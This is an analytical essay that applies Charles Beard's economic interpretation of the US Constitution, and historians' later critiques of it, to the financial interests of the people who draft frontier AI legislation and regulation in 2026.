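# Tracing the economic interests of people who draft AI rules, after Charles Beard's study of the US Constitution

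## What the method claims, and who drafts AI rules

In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States*, the American historian Charles Beard (1913) asked whether the men who wrote the Constitution owned the kinds of property that it made safer or more valuable. He checked each delegate for money lent at interest, government debt certificates, western land bought to resell, and stakes in shipping and manufacturing. He concluded that, with a few exceptions, they stood to gain, and he thought this explained much of what they wrote. Historians have disputed that conclusion ever since. The method is simple enough to apply to other rules, since it consists of finding out what a rule's drafters owned and checking whether that accounts for the rule.

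The same question arises in the debate over rules for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Drafters, meaning the people who write these rules or advise those who do, may own shares in the companies or depend on them for a salary or a grant. They include legislators, officials, staff, appointed experts, company employees and outside advisers.

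### The Constitution of 1787

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, gave Congress no power to tax. Congress could ask the thirteen states for money, but they did not send what it asked for, according to the official *Historical Note on Formation of the Constitution*. The Bureau of the Public Debt's *1776*, a short Treasury history, puts the government's debt at $43 million at the start of 1783. Congress could not pay even the interest, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2015). Twelve states agreed to let Congress collect duties to secure the debt, but the amendment needed all thirteen, and Rhode Island refused.

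The certificates of that debt, known as public securities, were therefore cheap. An investor could buy $100 of them for about $15 in 1786. By 1792 a new federal government had taken over the debt, and the replacement bonds sold for $121.50, according to the Bureau of the Public Debt. Much of Beard's case depends on this rise in price.

Congress approved a convention in Philadelphia for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. Fifty-five delegates attended between May and September 1787, meeting behind closed doors, and they wrote a new constitution instead. Thirty-nine signed it. The Articles required every state legislature to consent to an amendment, but the delegates provided that the new text would take effect once special conventions in nine states had ratified it. The National Archives' *The Constitution* explains that they chose conventions because they thought legislators would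 be reluctant to give up power to a national government. Some of the state conventions were closely divided. New York's ratified by 30 votes to 27, and Virginia's by a margin of 10 in a body of 168. Many politically active men were therefore on each side, and answering Beard's question requires studying both.

### From what a drafter owns to what a rule does

Beard would have liked to have an "economic biography" of everyone connected with the framing and adoption of the Constitution, perhaps 160,000 men, listing all the property that each man and his family owned. If men with the same amounts of the same kinds of property had split evenly for and against the Constitution, he wrote, then it had no ascertainable relation to economic groups. But if nearly all the merchants, lenders and security holders had supported it, and most of the opposition had come from debtors and from farmers without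 slaves, then a group of economic interests had made the Constitution because they expected to benefit from it. Beard conceded that nobody could collect all these facts and claimed only "a reasonable presumption" for his theory. The test is still sound, but it depends on comparing the two sides, because a list of what the supporters owned proves very little without the same list for the opponents.

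An argument of this kind makes four claims, and each leans on the one before it:

1. A drafter has an interest: the rule could make something that he or she owns worth more or less.
2. The interest shapes the drafter's position, meaning what he or she argues for.
3. The position shapes the text of the rule.
4. The text produces the outcome.

Each link in this chain needs its own evidence. Ledgers, wills and tax rolls can show a drafter's economic interests in 1787, and financial disclosures can do the same for some officials today. To link those interests to a position, a researcher needs a record of what the drafter said or how the drafter voted, and the same record for people with different holdings. Linking the position to the text requires successive drafts and some indication of who proposed which words. Prices, court cases and conduct in the years that follow can then show whether the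 text had the effects anyone expected.

Beard's book includes the case of Elbridge Gerry, a Massachusetts merchant with a large holding of public securities. Gerry argued in the Convention that the new government should have a duty, and not merely a power, to pay its creditors in full, a position that matched his financial interest. He then opposed ratification of the Constitution, even though it stood to make his securities more valuable. A researcher who knew only about his holdings would have correctly predicted his position on the debt but not his opposition to ratification.

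In the most common version of the argument, the framers owned certificates, the certificates rose in value, and so the framers wrote the Constitution to make them rise. The first two points are evidence of the framers' interest and of the outcome, but not of what the delegates argued for or how the words got into the text. Beard himself granted that the farmers and debtors who opposed the Constitution may have benefited from it too. If both sides gained, the gain cannot explain why only one side supported the Constitution.

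Beard was less careful about how an interest turns into a position. He began his chapter on the delegates by denying that he wanted to show they had made the Constitution for their personal benefit, and he considered it unimportant how many dollars they had made. He wanted to know whether they understood the interests of distinct groups from their own experience of owning the same kinds of property. Yet in his opening chapter he had said that the "direct, impelling motive" was the advantages the beneficiaries expected for themselves. These two theories need different evidence. A delegate who sold all his certificates a week before the Convention would still have known how creditors think, but he would have had nothing to gain by helping them. The same is true of a former AI company employee who has sold their shares and now advises a legislator.

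### Regulatory capture

People who complain about AI companies' influence on AI rules usually call it regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and Moss (2014) collected studies of the subject in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition, as quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is that regulation, as written or as applied, repeatedly favours the companies it governs over the public, and that this happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture in this sense has to say what the public interest required, which is often the hardest part, and then show that the industry intended the departure from it and worked to bring it about.

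*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper on technology regulation, cites a much looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. By that definition, a company that talks a legislator out of a plain technical error has captured the legislator. The narrow definition is the useful one here because a claim of capture that uses it can turn out to be false.

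Many claims of capture have never been put to that test. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the Act would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to. In a later case, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits could just as well have stayed stable because of inertia, broad public support, or the many points at which American institutions can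 block a change of policy.

Capture and Beard's chain overlap but differ. Beard was interested in what the drafters themselves owned. A drafter with a large shareholding can still write a rule that the industry hates. An industry can also capture a rule by being the drafters' only source of technical advice, even if they own none of its shares. That risk is serious for AI, because policymakers who know they lack expertise go to those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* points out that in this field those are the dominant technology companies.

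A recent claim about Colorado's AI Act is of the kind that needs checking. In March 2026, MacCleery wrote in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that the Act had just lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments, and that more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to gut it. She also quotes a state senator who told the chamber that its members had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". The senator's testimony is better evidence than a count of lobbyists, but it doesn't show which deletions the lobbyists asked for and which the legislators would have made without them.

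### Who drafts AI rules, and which rules are in dispute

Legislators and their staff put their names to most of the texts. In the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. State legislators started earlier, and California and New York already have frontier AI statutes.

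Advisers in the executive branch also draft AI rules, sometimes out of public view. The White House published a national framework for AI legislation in March 2026. That summer it gave a handful of technology companies the outline of a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, but it had not published the specifics when the IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* appeared. In the European Union, independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models.

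Companies take part through lobbying and technical advice, and research and advocacy groups, which depend on funders of their own, do much the same. Their contribution to a text is hard to measure. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases and argued for a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Act would require independent audits, which matches his position, but endorsing it after the fact does not make Fathom a drafter. Beyer said that he and his colleagues were still seeking input on the SAFE AI Act from "experts and safety leaders", in the press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The release does not name these people, and researchers cannot write their economic biographies without their names.

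The least contested rules are transparency duties, which require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on the published frameworks. Disagreement starts over who has to comply. The June draft applied this duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news syndicator ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. Thresholds like these are promising for Beard's method because one can name the companies on either side.

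The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that developers above a set level of computing power submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer. The proposals conflict on liability. The White House framework urged Congress to shield developers,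 while the SAFE AI draft would make them liable when unintended actions of their models harm third parties.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still promoting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and by December, according to Transformer, a revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws either. Anyone who explains such a bill by its sponsors' holdings therefore has to specify which version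 they mean.

### How the AI case differs from 1787

Beard studied fifty-five delegates to one convention, which produced one text by one closing date, whereas AI rules come from many bodies. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and the states, the White House and the European Union write their own rules. A researcher must therefore choose which texts and people to study, and one who chooses after seeing people's financial holdings can produce almost any pattern. Votes are also scarce. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

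The property is different too. Everyone in 1787 could see that public securities would rise if the new government succeeded. Two weeks before the signing, Nicholas Gilman, a delegate from New Hampshire, wrote home urging his state's towns to buy them at once, since under "an efficient Government" they might cost six or eight times as much. The main assets at stake in AI rules are shares in private or newly listed companies, and a rule's effect on them is much harder to predict. A testing requirement costs a developer money but may also keep smaller rivals out, as Viscusi suspected of the cotton dust limits, so it could raise or lower the developer's share price. Private companies' shares also have no daily price, and while Beard could look up holders by name in the surviving Treasury ledgers, these companies seldom publish a list of their shareholders.

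## How Beard reconstructed what the framers owned

Beard took his theory from James Madison, one of the men he was studying. Madison, a delegate from Virginia, joined Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in writing *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging voters to support ratification. In the tenth essay, he argued that people form opposing parties mainly because they own different amounts and kinds of property. Creditors and debtors, landowners and merchants come to see public questions differently, and Madison thought the main task of lawmaking was to regulate their competing interests. He allowed that people also fight over trivial distinctions, but called unequal property the "most common and durable" source of conflict. Beard left less room for other causes when he paraphrased Madison, writing that the theories of government people hold "are emotional reactions to their property interests".

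Most American writers on the Constitution had taken a different view from Beard's. The historian George Bancroft had seen a divine power at work in it, and Chief Justice John Marshall had held that the government came from the people and existed for their benefit. Beard objected that "the general good" has no meaning until someone names the individuals who benefit.

### Who had reason to want a new government

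Beard began with a survey of property in 1787. He divided it into realty (land) and personalty (movable wealth such as money, debt certificates, trading stock and ships). He also counted land bought for resale as personalty. In his conclusions, he named four groups that the Articles of Confederation had hurt: people with money to lend, holders of public securities, manufacturers, and those in trade and shipping. The survey adds a fifth group, speculators in western land.

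Each had a grievance. State legislatures had issued paper money, which lost value and let debtors repay lenders with less than they had borrowed. They had also passed "stay laws" that delayed the collection of debts. Congress was not paying interest on its certificates. Manufacturers had no national tariff, and American ships faced British restrictions. Speculators could not sell western land at a good price while the government was too weak to defeat the Indians and open the frontier to settlers.

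Americans held about $60 million in government securities in the spring of 1787, and Beard guessed that the owners gained at least $40 million from the Constitution and the financial system that followed. That gain was about a tenth of the taxable value of all the land in the thirteen states, or ten dollars for every inhabitant. Beard pointed out that not all of it was profit. Someone who had lent the government money during the war and kept the certificate was mostly getting his own money back, while a speculator who had bought it cheaply made a fortune.

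Beard needed evidence that particular groups expected a new government to help them, not that the whole country was in distress, which he doubted. Benjamin Franklin wrote early in 1787 that farmers were getting good prices and that a small number of people could always "make a great clamour". Petitions to the first Congress supplied some of the evidence Beard needed. In the spring of 1789, tradesmen and manufacturers in Baltimore, New York, Philadelphia and Boston asked for protection from foreign competition. The New Yorkers wrote that they had seen the remedy in the Constitution and supported it for that reason. Daniel Carroll and James McHenry, who had both sat in the Convention, signed the Baltimore petition. Unlike a ledger, these documents connect an interest to a position in the petitioners' own words.

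Beard placed the small farmers, many of them in debt, on the other side, along with the great landlords of the Hudson valley. The landlords had used New York's import duties to keep taxes off their land, and would lose those duties to the federal government. In the introduction to the 1935 edition, Beard softened his claim about the landlords, accepting the historian Thomas Cochran's correction that they also held public securities and that many of them therefore favoured a federal revenue. A man who owned both land and securities had reasons to support the Constitution and reasons to oppose it. To predict his choice, a researcher would need to know how much he had of each and what he expected to happen to both.

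The southern planters were also hard for the theory to explain. They exported crops and wanted cheap shipping, so a Congress that could favour northern ships threatened them. Beard answered that they also feared slave revolts, and that the protection of federal troops outweighed this risk. This is plausible, but if they had opposed the Constitution, he could have explained that just as easily.

### Searching the ledgers

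Beard wrote economic biographies of the fifty-five delegates, because nobody could write them for 160,000 people. He used a set of records that no historian had used for this purpose.

These records exist because of the way the new government took over the old debt. From 1790 holders brought their certificates to a loan office, one in each state, or to the Treasury itself, and exchanged them for new federal stock. Clerks entered the names and amounts. Beard listed what a complete set of these books would show:

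1. who first received each certificate;
2. who bought it later;
3. who held it when the Convention met;
4. who traded between the Convention and the exchange;
5. who brought it in;
6. for whom the brokers were acting.

No state's surviving books showed all six. Nearly a third of the business had gone through the Treasury, and most of the Treasury's books were missing. A few years earlier, an attendant had sold at least a cart-load of the old records to a junk dealer. Beard could use some of the remaining records only after someone brought in a vacuum cleaner.

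Beard looked up each delegate in alphabetical order. Most of the entries he found date from the 1790s, and he assumed that the delegates who appeared in them had already been creditors in 1787. Later historians attacked this assumption. He filled the gaps from biographies, though he complained that biographers seldom explained how their heroes made a living. He took the number of slaves many delegates owned from the 1790 census. For George Washington, he used the schedule attached to Washington's will, which listed property worth $530,000, including more than 35,000 acres in Virginia and along the western rivers.

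The results are uneven. Of William Paterson, a delegate from New Jersey, Beard wrote only that "a by no means extensive search" had turned up nothing about his later interests. In other cases he inferred a lot from limited evidence. The exchange had produced three kinds of stock, two paying 6 per cent and one paying 3 per cent. The books showed that George Clymer of Pennsylvania had a little over $3,000 of the 3 per cent stock, so Beard assumed that he had owned the other two in proportion and credited him with more than $10,000. Daniel of St. Thomas Jenifer of Maryland died in 1790, and the holding of nearly $6,000 that Beard found belonged to his son. Beard listed both Clymer and Jenifer among the larger holders.

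### Hugh Williamson

Beard's entry for Hugh Williamson of North Carolina is one of the fuller ones. Williamson, the son of a tradesman who had come from Dublin, studied divinity and practised medicine in Philadelphia. During the Revolution he traded with the West Indies, first from Charleston and then from Edenton. Beard found him in the loan-office books for December 1791 with $2,444.84 of federal stock. That alone would not have put him among the larger holders, but his correspondence shows that in 1793 he gave Hamilton "the smallest of two large trunks", full of stock, to transfer to New York. He also had claims to land in the West.

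His financial interest is therefore fairly clear, although both records of his securities date from after the Convention. His position is also clear, since he opposed paper money in North Carolina and published an essay against it. In 1783 he was among the leaders in Congress who wanted it to have its own revenue, which it could have used to pay its creditors.

On 2 June 1788, while the states were still deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, Williamson wrote to Madison, "I conceive that my opinions are not biassed by private Interests". He added that he had claims to a considerable quantity of western land and was fully persuaded that its value "must be increased by an efficient federal Government".

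The letter is excellent evidence for Beard's claim that speculators understood what the Constitution would do for them. Williamson knew what he owned and expected its value to rise. But he denied that this had influenced him, and the ledgers can't show whether he was right. A merchant who had traded under thirteen sets of state laws had other reasons to want a stronger government. One would have to check whether North Carolina merchants who had no western land were any less keen on it.

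Williamson used a different argument when he defended the Constitution in a letter to the governor of his state, written with his fellow delegates William Blount and Richard Dobbs Spaight. They explained that the rules on direct taxes would favour North Carolina. Its land was worth more per person than that of the eastern states, yet it would pay no more per person, and only three of every five slaves would count. This argument appealed to the interests of the state's taxpayers. It does not show what moved Williamson himself, since drafters often argue from other people's interests.

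### Sorting the delegates

After the biographies, Beard sorted the delegates by what they owned. The table lists his totals beside the parts of the Constitution he thought benefited each kind of property. One delegate can appear in several rows.

| Property | Delegates, of 55 | What the Constitution offered, as Beard read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public securities | 40, of whom 24 held more than about $5,000 | Federal power to tax, and a clause recognising the old debts |
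| Money lent at interest | 24 | Bans on state paper money and on state laws impairing contracts |
| Slaves | 15 | Federal troops in case of revolt, and better security for the return of people who escaped |
| Land held for speculation | 14 | An army for the frontier, and federal control of the territories |
| Trade, manufacturing or shipping | 11 | Federal power over commerce, including tariffs |

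He added that most of the delegates were lawyers, that most came from towns on or near the coast, and that none was a small farmer or mechanic by his own economic interests. His headline figure was that "at least five-sixths" of the members stood to gain directly and personally from their work. Beard does not show how he reached this figure, but counting the names in his lists gives the same result. Of the 55 members, 46 appear under at least one heading other than slaves, which is just over five-sixths.

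Large and small stakes count equally in the fraction. Five of those 46 men qualify only because they held public securities, less than about $5,000 each. One of the five is Spaight, a planter with 71 slaves, whose recorded holding came to a few dollars. That amount is unlikely to have affected his view of the Constitution. Beard also overlooked Franklin, who had lent the old Congress £3,000, but learned of the omission by 1935. In February 1788 Franklin wrote that his certificates were worth only a sixth of their face value but that he hoped they would "mend" once the new government was established.

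Beard wrote far less about the men who opposed the Constitution, and he could not run his own test without knowing what they owned. He noticed that some delegates who refused to support it had considerable property at stake, and his list of larger security holders includes John Lansing of New York. He dealt with these men in a footnote, where he wrote that definite economic reasons could account for the refusal of Lansing and three others and that this was "a minor detail".

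### Reading the text for its beneficiaries

Beard's last step was to connect the framers' property to the text of the Constitution. He admitted that it does not look like an economic document, since it gives no class special privileges and does not even require voters or members of Congress to own property. He thought its purposes could be seen only in letters, pamphlets, the surviving notes of the debates and, above all, *The Federalist*.

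Beard's best example is the Constitution's lack of a property requirement for members of Congress. On 26 July 1787 George Mason of Virginia moved to require members to own land and to bar anyone who owed the United States money or had unsettled accounts with it. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected that barring people with unsettled accounts would exclude citizens who had lent to their country and were still waiting for the government to settle with them. He called an English precedent that Mason had cited "a scheme of the landed against the monied interest". Madison argued that a small land requirement would be no safeguard, because many landowners were debtors who went into the legislatures to escape their creditors, while a large one would exclude merchants and manufacturers. The Convention struck out the land requirement by ten votes to one and then rejected the rest of the motion.

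Beard concluded that the delegates left out a property test because the only one they could have passed would have favoured the wrong kind of property. The debate supports him. It includes a proposal, the reasons people gave against it, and a vote that removed the words, and this sort of evidence can link a position to a text. But the positions delegates took match their individual holdings much less well. Mason, Charles Pinckney and Elbridge Gerry, who all spoke for the motion at first, held securities, Pinckney and Gerry in large amounts. Morris, who defended the public creditors, told the Convention that he held no securities, and Beard's search supported his claim. Madison had none either. Of the opponents Beard quotes, only Rufus King of Massachusetts was a large holder.

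For most other clauses Beard relied on *The Federalist*, which he called the finest study in the economic interpretation of politics in any language. *The Federalist* promised merchants a navy that could win them trading privileges abroad, landowners a government that would live on duties rather than land taxes, and creditors a ban on states issuing paper money. Beard granted that the essays were addressed to voters and that their tone was adjusted accordingly. But an argument aimed at creditors is evidence that its writer thought they would find it persuasive, and much weaker evidence of why the delegates had written the clause several months earlier.

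A private letter from Madison to Thomas Jefferson in October 1787 is better evidence. Madison wrote that unjust state laws had done more to produce the Convention than the weakness of Congress had. Beard connected this with the Constitution's bans on states issuing paper money and passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts. He wrote that these bans contained the chief demands of personalty.

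The delegates sometimes attributed one another's positions to economic interest, as Beard later did. When Virginians spoke against importing slaves, Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina replied that Virginia already had more slaves than it needed, and that a ban would raise their value. Beard thought Virginians did have this interest, and noted that Virginia and Maryland had already banned the trade themselves. Neither Pinckney nor Beard could show that a Virginian who called the trade wrong was thinking of the price of slaves.

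### Personal gain or shared experience

The evidence Beard collected supports one of his two theories of motive better than the other. The personal-gain thesis is that the delegates expected the Constitution to make them richer. The group-experience thesis is that they had learned from their own property what creditors, merchants or speculators need from a government, and that this shaped what seemed reasonable to them.

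Beard did not keep to a distinction that might reconcile the "direct, impelling motive" of his first chapter with the disclaimer in his fifth. The first chapter was about the people who led the movement and expected to benefit, and he may have been thinking of whole classes, while the fifth was about individual delegates. Yet at the end of the fifth chapter he wrote about what the delegates themselves stood to gain, saying that five-sixths of the members were "immediately, directly, and personally interested". A page or so later he turned to what they had learned, concluding that they "knew through their personal experiences in economic affairs" what the new government would do.

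The two theses predict different things. If the motive was personal gain, the size and date of a holding should matter, and a man with $50,000 in certificates should have worked harder to protect them than a man with $500. If the motive came from experience, a loss years earlier could matter more than any current holding. Roger Sherman of Connecticut lost money as a young storekeeper when the local paper currency fell, and he fought paper money for the rest of his life. Debtors had repaid Washington nearly £10,000 in depreciated paper, at times worth as little as an eighth of its face value. The ban on paper money could not recover these losses, but both men had reason to know why a creditor would want one.

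This creates a difficulty for Beard's use of the Treasury books, because his new evidence consists mostly of dollar amounts, which he had dismissed as unimportant. To show that experience had shaped the delegates' opinions, he needed letters, speeches and business histories. He had some of these, and in a later chapter he went through the delegates again to set out their political views.

As the first Secretary of the Treasury, Hamilton designed the system that paid the security holders in full, and his enemies accused him of profiting from it. Beard examined the charge over several pages and found that Hamilton had owned about $800 of federal stock and five shares in a western land company, and that he had died poor. Hamilton's father-in-law and brother-in-law were both large holders, and Hamilton bought and sold stock for his brother-in-law through agents while in office. Beard nevertheless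 concluded that Hamilton had been moved by "large policies of government". Hamilton is therefore an exception to the personal-gain thesis, even though he did the most for the creditors and still counts among the 40 security holders and the 14 land speculators.

Hamilton fits the group-experience thesis because he knew the financiers and understood their business, but almost anyone could fit it on such terms, which makes it harder to refute. Beard also did not apply the thesis consistently. According to History News Network's *Charles Beard was Actually a Hamiltonian*, he thought that Madison could take "a more disinterested view" of Hamilton's plan for the debt because Madison had no public securities. This implies that delegates who owned many securities were less disinterested, which is close to the personal-gain thesis Beard had disclaimed. The article defends Beard against the charge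 that he was hostile to the framers, but concedes that he conflated the interests of classes, groups and individuals.

In his 1935 introduction, Beard responded to critics who had accused him of claiming that the delegates worked "merely for their own pockets". He called this false and quoted the disclaimer from his fifth chapter. He noted that he had called the book "an" economic interpretation, not "the" interpretation, and said he had stressed economic conflict because his teachers had left it out. He wrote that he had read Marx, but that the idea of conflict between economic groups had appeared in Aristotle and Madison long before. He did not believe that economic interests had settled every detail of the text, but he still thought they came nearer than anything else to explaining great changes such as the making of the Constitution.

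Beard reissued the 1913 text unchanged. In the paragraph that contains the phrase "direct, impelling motive", he had also written, in a later sentence, that "ultimate causes lie beyond our horizon". He quoted the later sentence in the introduction but did not mention the motive.

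## What historians found when they recounted the holdings

Beard's interpretation caused a sensation in 1913, and within a few years it was the standard account. In *The Constitution: Was It An Economic Document?*, written in the late 1950s, the historian Henry Steele Commager recalled that scholars had dismissed anyone who objected as a professional patriot or a naive academic. Around the time Commager wrote, another historian tested Beard's conclusions against Beard's own sources, and a third repeated the research on a far larger scale.

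Robert E. Brown (1956), in *Charles Beard and the Constitution*, went through Beard's book page by page and asked whether each conclusion followed from the evidence Beard gave. Brown also disputed Beard's account of a minority with movable wealth prevailing over a mass of small farmers. He argued that most white men owned some land and could vote, so a constitution that landowners disliked would have had little chance. Beard had granted that "the wide distribution of real property created an extensive electorate", though he thought the holders of movable wealth were better organised.

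In *We the People* (1958), Forrest McDonald compiled economic biographies of the 55 delegates at Philadelphia and about 1,750 members of the state ratifying conventions. The state conventions provide a better test of Beard's theory because their members voted on the finished text, and hundreds voted against it, so McDonald could compare the property of the two sides. He worked state by state, grouping the states by whether they had favoured the Constitution, opposed it or been divided.

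McDonald concluded that the differences between the property of supporters and opponents of ratification "were negligible" (quoted in Graber 2014, *Beard & Uber-Beard*). He found that holders of public securities, whom Beard had thought were the driving force behind ratification, were as numerous among the opponents as among the supporters. According to a column published by FEE, a free-market foundation, McDonald told the conservative writer Russell Kirk that Beard's view was "entirely incompatible with the facts".

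### When the delegates acquired their securities

Most of Beard's ledger entries date from the 1790s, so they seldom show when a delegate got his certificates. A delegate whose name first appears in 1791 may have lent money to Congress during the war, or he may have bought certificates from a broker after ratification. If he bought them later, his holding was a result of the Constitution and can't have been his reason for writing it.

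Abraham Baldwin of Georgia is a good example. Beard could not find Georgia's ledgers, but he found Baldwin in the books of Connecticut, his native state, with about $2,500 of stock in April 1792, half of what Beard required for his list of larger holders. Baldwin could have reached the list only with Treasury entries for several thousand dollars, dated 1797 and 1804. Beard thought these were probably old certificates that Baldwin had exchanged at the Treasury, and he counted Baldwin as a larger holder, though he admitted that they might be investments made "after the great appreciation had taken place".

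Beard's only evidence for Richard Bassett of Delaware was the remains of "an old account" worth a few hundred dollars, in books from 1796 and 1797. He reasoned that Bassett, as a member of Congress, would have dealt directly with the Treasury, whose early books were missing, and put him on the list of minor holders. James McHenry of Maryland had an old account of $6,970.90 in the books for 1797, the same kind of evidence for a much larger sum. But Beard wrote that McHenry did not appear to be an original holder, and left him off both lists.

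Beard defended his assumption about dates in a footnote, writing that it was "hardly to be supposed" that many delegates would have sunk to mere speculation. His own biographies make this hard to accept. He wrote that Elbridge Gerry and James McClurg had bought certificates to speculate, and he described Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey as a notorious speculator who once asked a business partner to burn a letter. He also remarked that John Lansing of New York had stayed at the Convention long enough to learn what a stronger government would do for securities, "for" in January 1791 he brought in more than $7,000 of them. That remark makes sense only if Lansing bought them after going to Philadelphia, which also undermines Beard's assumption.

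Better evidence survives for a few men. Nicholas Gilman's papers include a list of certificates worth $5,400.67 he owned on 9 December 1786, and a receipt for interest he collected in June 1787, while the Convention was sitting. Gerry was drawing about $3,500 a year in interest shortly before it met. The late ledgers can also understate a delegate's holding. Washington complained early in 1787 that he had to sell certificates at twenty to one, and anything he sold then would not have been in his name in the 1790s. Lowering the total of 40 holders is therefore not enough to correct it.

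Dates matter just as much for people who draft AI rules. A financial disclosure that lists shares in an AI company a year after a vote does not show that the legislator owned them when the bill was being written.

### Land, slaves and securities

Brown and McDonald also objected to how Beard classified the delegates. He presented the Constitution as the work of men with personalty, but many had most of their wealth in land. Washington is on the list of larger security holders because he held $6,246 of federal stock, which was little more than 1 per cent of the property in the schedule attached to his will. Land and town lots made up about half. Bassett inherited 6,000 acres of some of the best land in his region, and his few hundred dollars of stock can hardly have mattered by comparison.

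Beard's categories add to the problem. He counted land held for resale as personalty, or movable property, so a tract's classification depended on its owner's plans, which few records reveal. He also counted slaves as personalty, so a planter whose whole living came from his land could appear in the survey as an owner of movable property. Beard had reasons for both choices, since the new government might protect both western land and slaves. But if planters and land speculators count as holders of personalty, it is difficult to find a rich man outside that group.

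Beard's argument required the Constitution's rich opponents to hold different kinds of property from its supporters. According to Marquette University Law School's *Remembering a Classic Work of Constitutional History* (2013), he thought the opponents' wealth was in land and that they were not heavily invested in western speculation. George Mason of Virginia does not fit that description. He left 60,000 acres in Kentucky, some 300 slaves, more than $50,000 of other movable property, and at least $30,000 in debts owed to him. Gerry, a merchant with shares in an Ohio land company, fits even less well. Beard himself listed both men as land speculators.

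Even when a man owned a lot of securities, they may not explain why he supported the Constitution. Richard Hofstadter, in *Charles Beard and The Founding Fathers* (1968), pointed out that any substantial merchant with interests beyond his own town was likely to hold some public debt, because there was so much of it. Such a man might have supported the Constitution because he was a merchant, and would have done so without the securities. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need merchants who held no securities and security holders who were not merchants.

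### What the opponents owned

The most serious fault in Beard's study is that it did not systematically compare the supporters' property with the opponents'. His lists contain enough information for a rough comparison of the delegates at Philadelphia. Historians usually count seven of the 55 delegates as opponents. Gerry, Mason and Edmund Randolph stayed to the end and refused to sign. Lansing, Robert Yates, Luther Martin and John Francis Mercer left early and opposed the Constitution in their states.

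| Opponent | State | Beard's list of holders | What Beard found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbridge Gerry | Massachusetts | Larger | About $3,500 a year in interest before the Convention |
| John Lansing | New York | Larger | More than $7,000 in January 1791 |
| Edmund Randolph | Virginia | Larger | $10,000 to $15,000 at about the start of the new government |
| Luther Martin | Maryland | Minor | $1,992.67 in June 1791, with a few other entries |
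| John Francis Mercer | Maryland | Minor | "A moderate amount" |
| George Mason | Virginia | Minor | A few hundred dollars |
| Robert Yates | New York | Neither | Nothing, though several of his family dealt heavily |

Six of the seven held securities. The next table compares the seven with the other 48 delegates. The table is original to this report and uses Beard's two lists as he printed them.

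| Delegates | Number | Held any securities | Held more than about $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 7 | 6 (86%) | 3 (43%) |
| All others | 48 | 34 (71%) | 21 (44%) |

Delegates who opposed the Constitution owned securities slightly more often than the other delegates, and were about as likely to own a large amount. If owning securities had led delegates to support the Constitution, the opponents should have owned them less often. Knowing who was on Beard's lists would not have helped anyone predict who would oppose the Constitution.

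Seven men are too few to support a much stronger conclusion than that. If Beard had missed Mason's few hundred dollars, the opponents' share would have been 71 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Randolph is a doubtful opponent, since he backed ratification in Virginia the following year. Counting him with the others leaves five holders among six opponents (83 per cent) and 35 among the other 49 (71 per cent). The 48 were not all active supporters either, because nine had left before the signing.

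Correcting Beard's known mistakes doesn't change the total. Removing Jenifer and William Livingston, whose supposed holding was also in his son's name, and adding McHenry and Franklin still leaves 34 holders among the 48.

James Madison, who did as much as anyone to bring about the Constitution, is on neither list of holders, nor on any of Beard's other property lists. Teaching American History's *Economic Interests of the Delegates* calls the omission odd, given how heavily Beard relied on Madison to prove his thesis.

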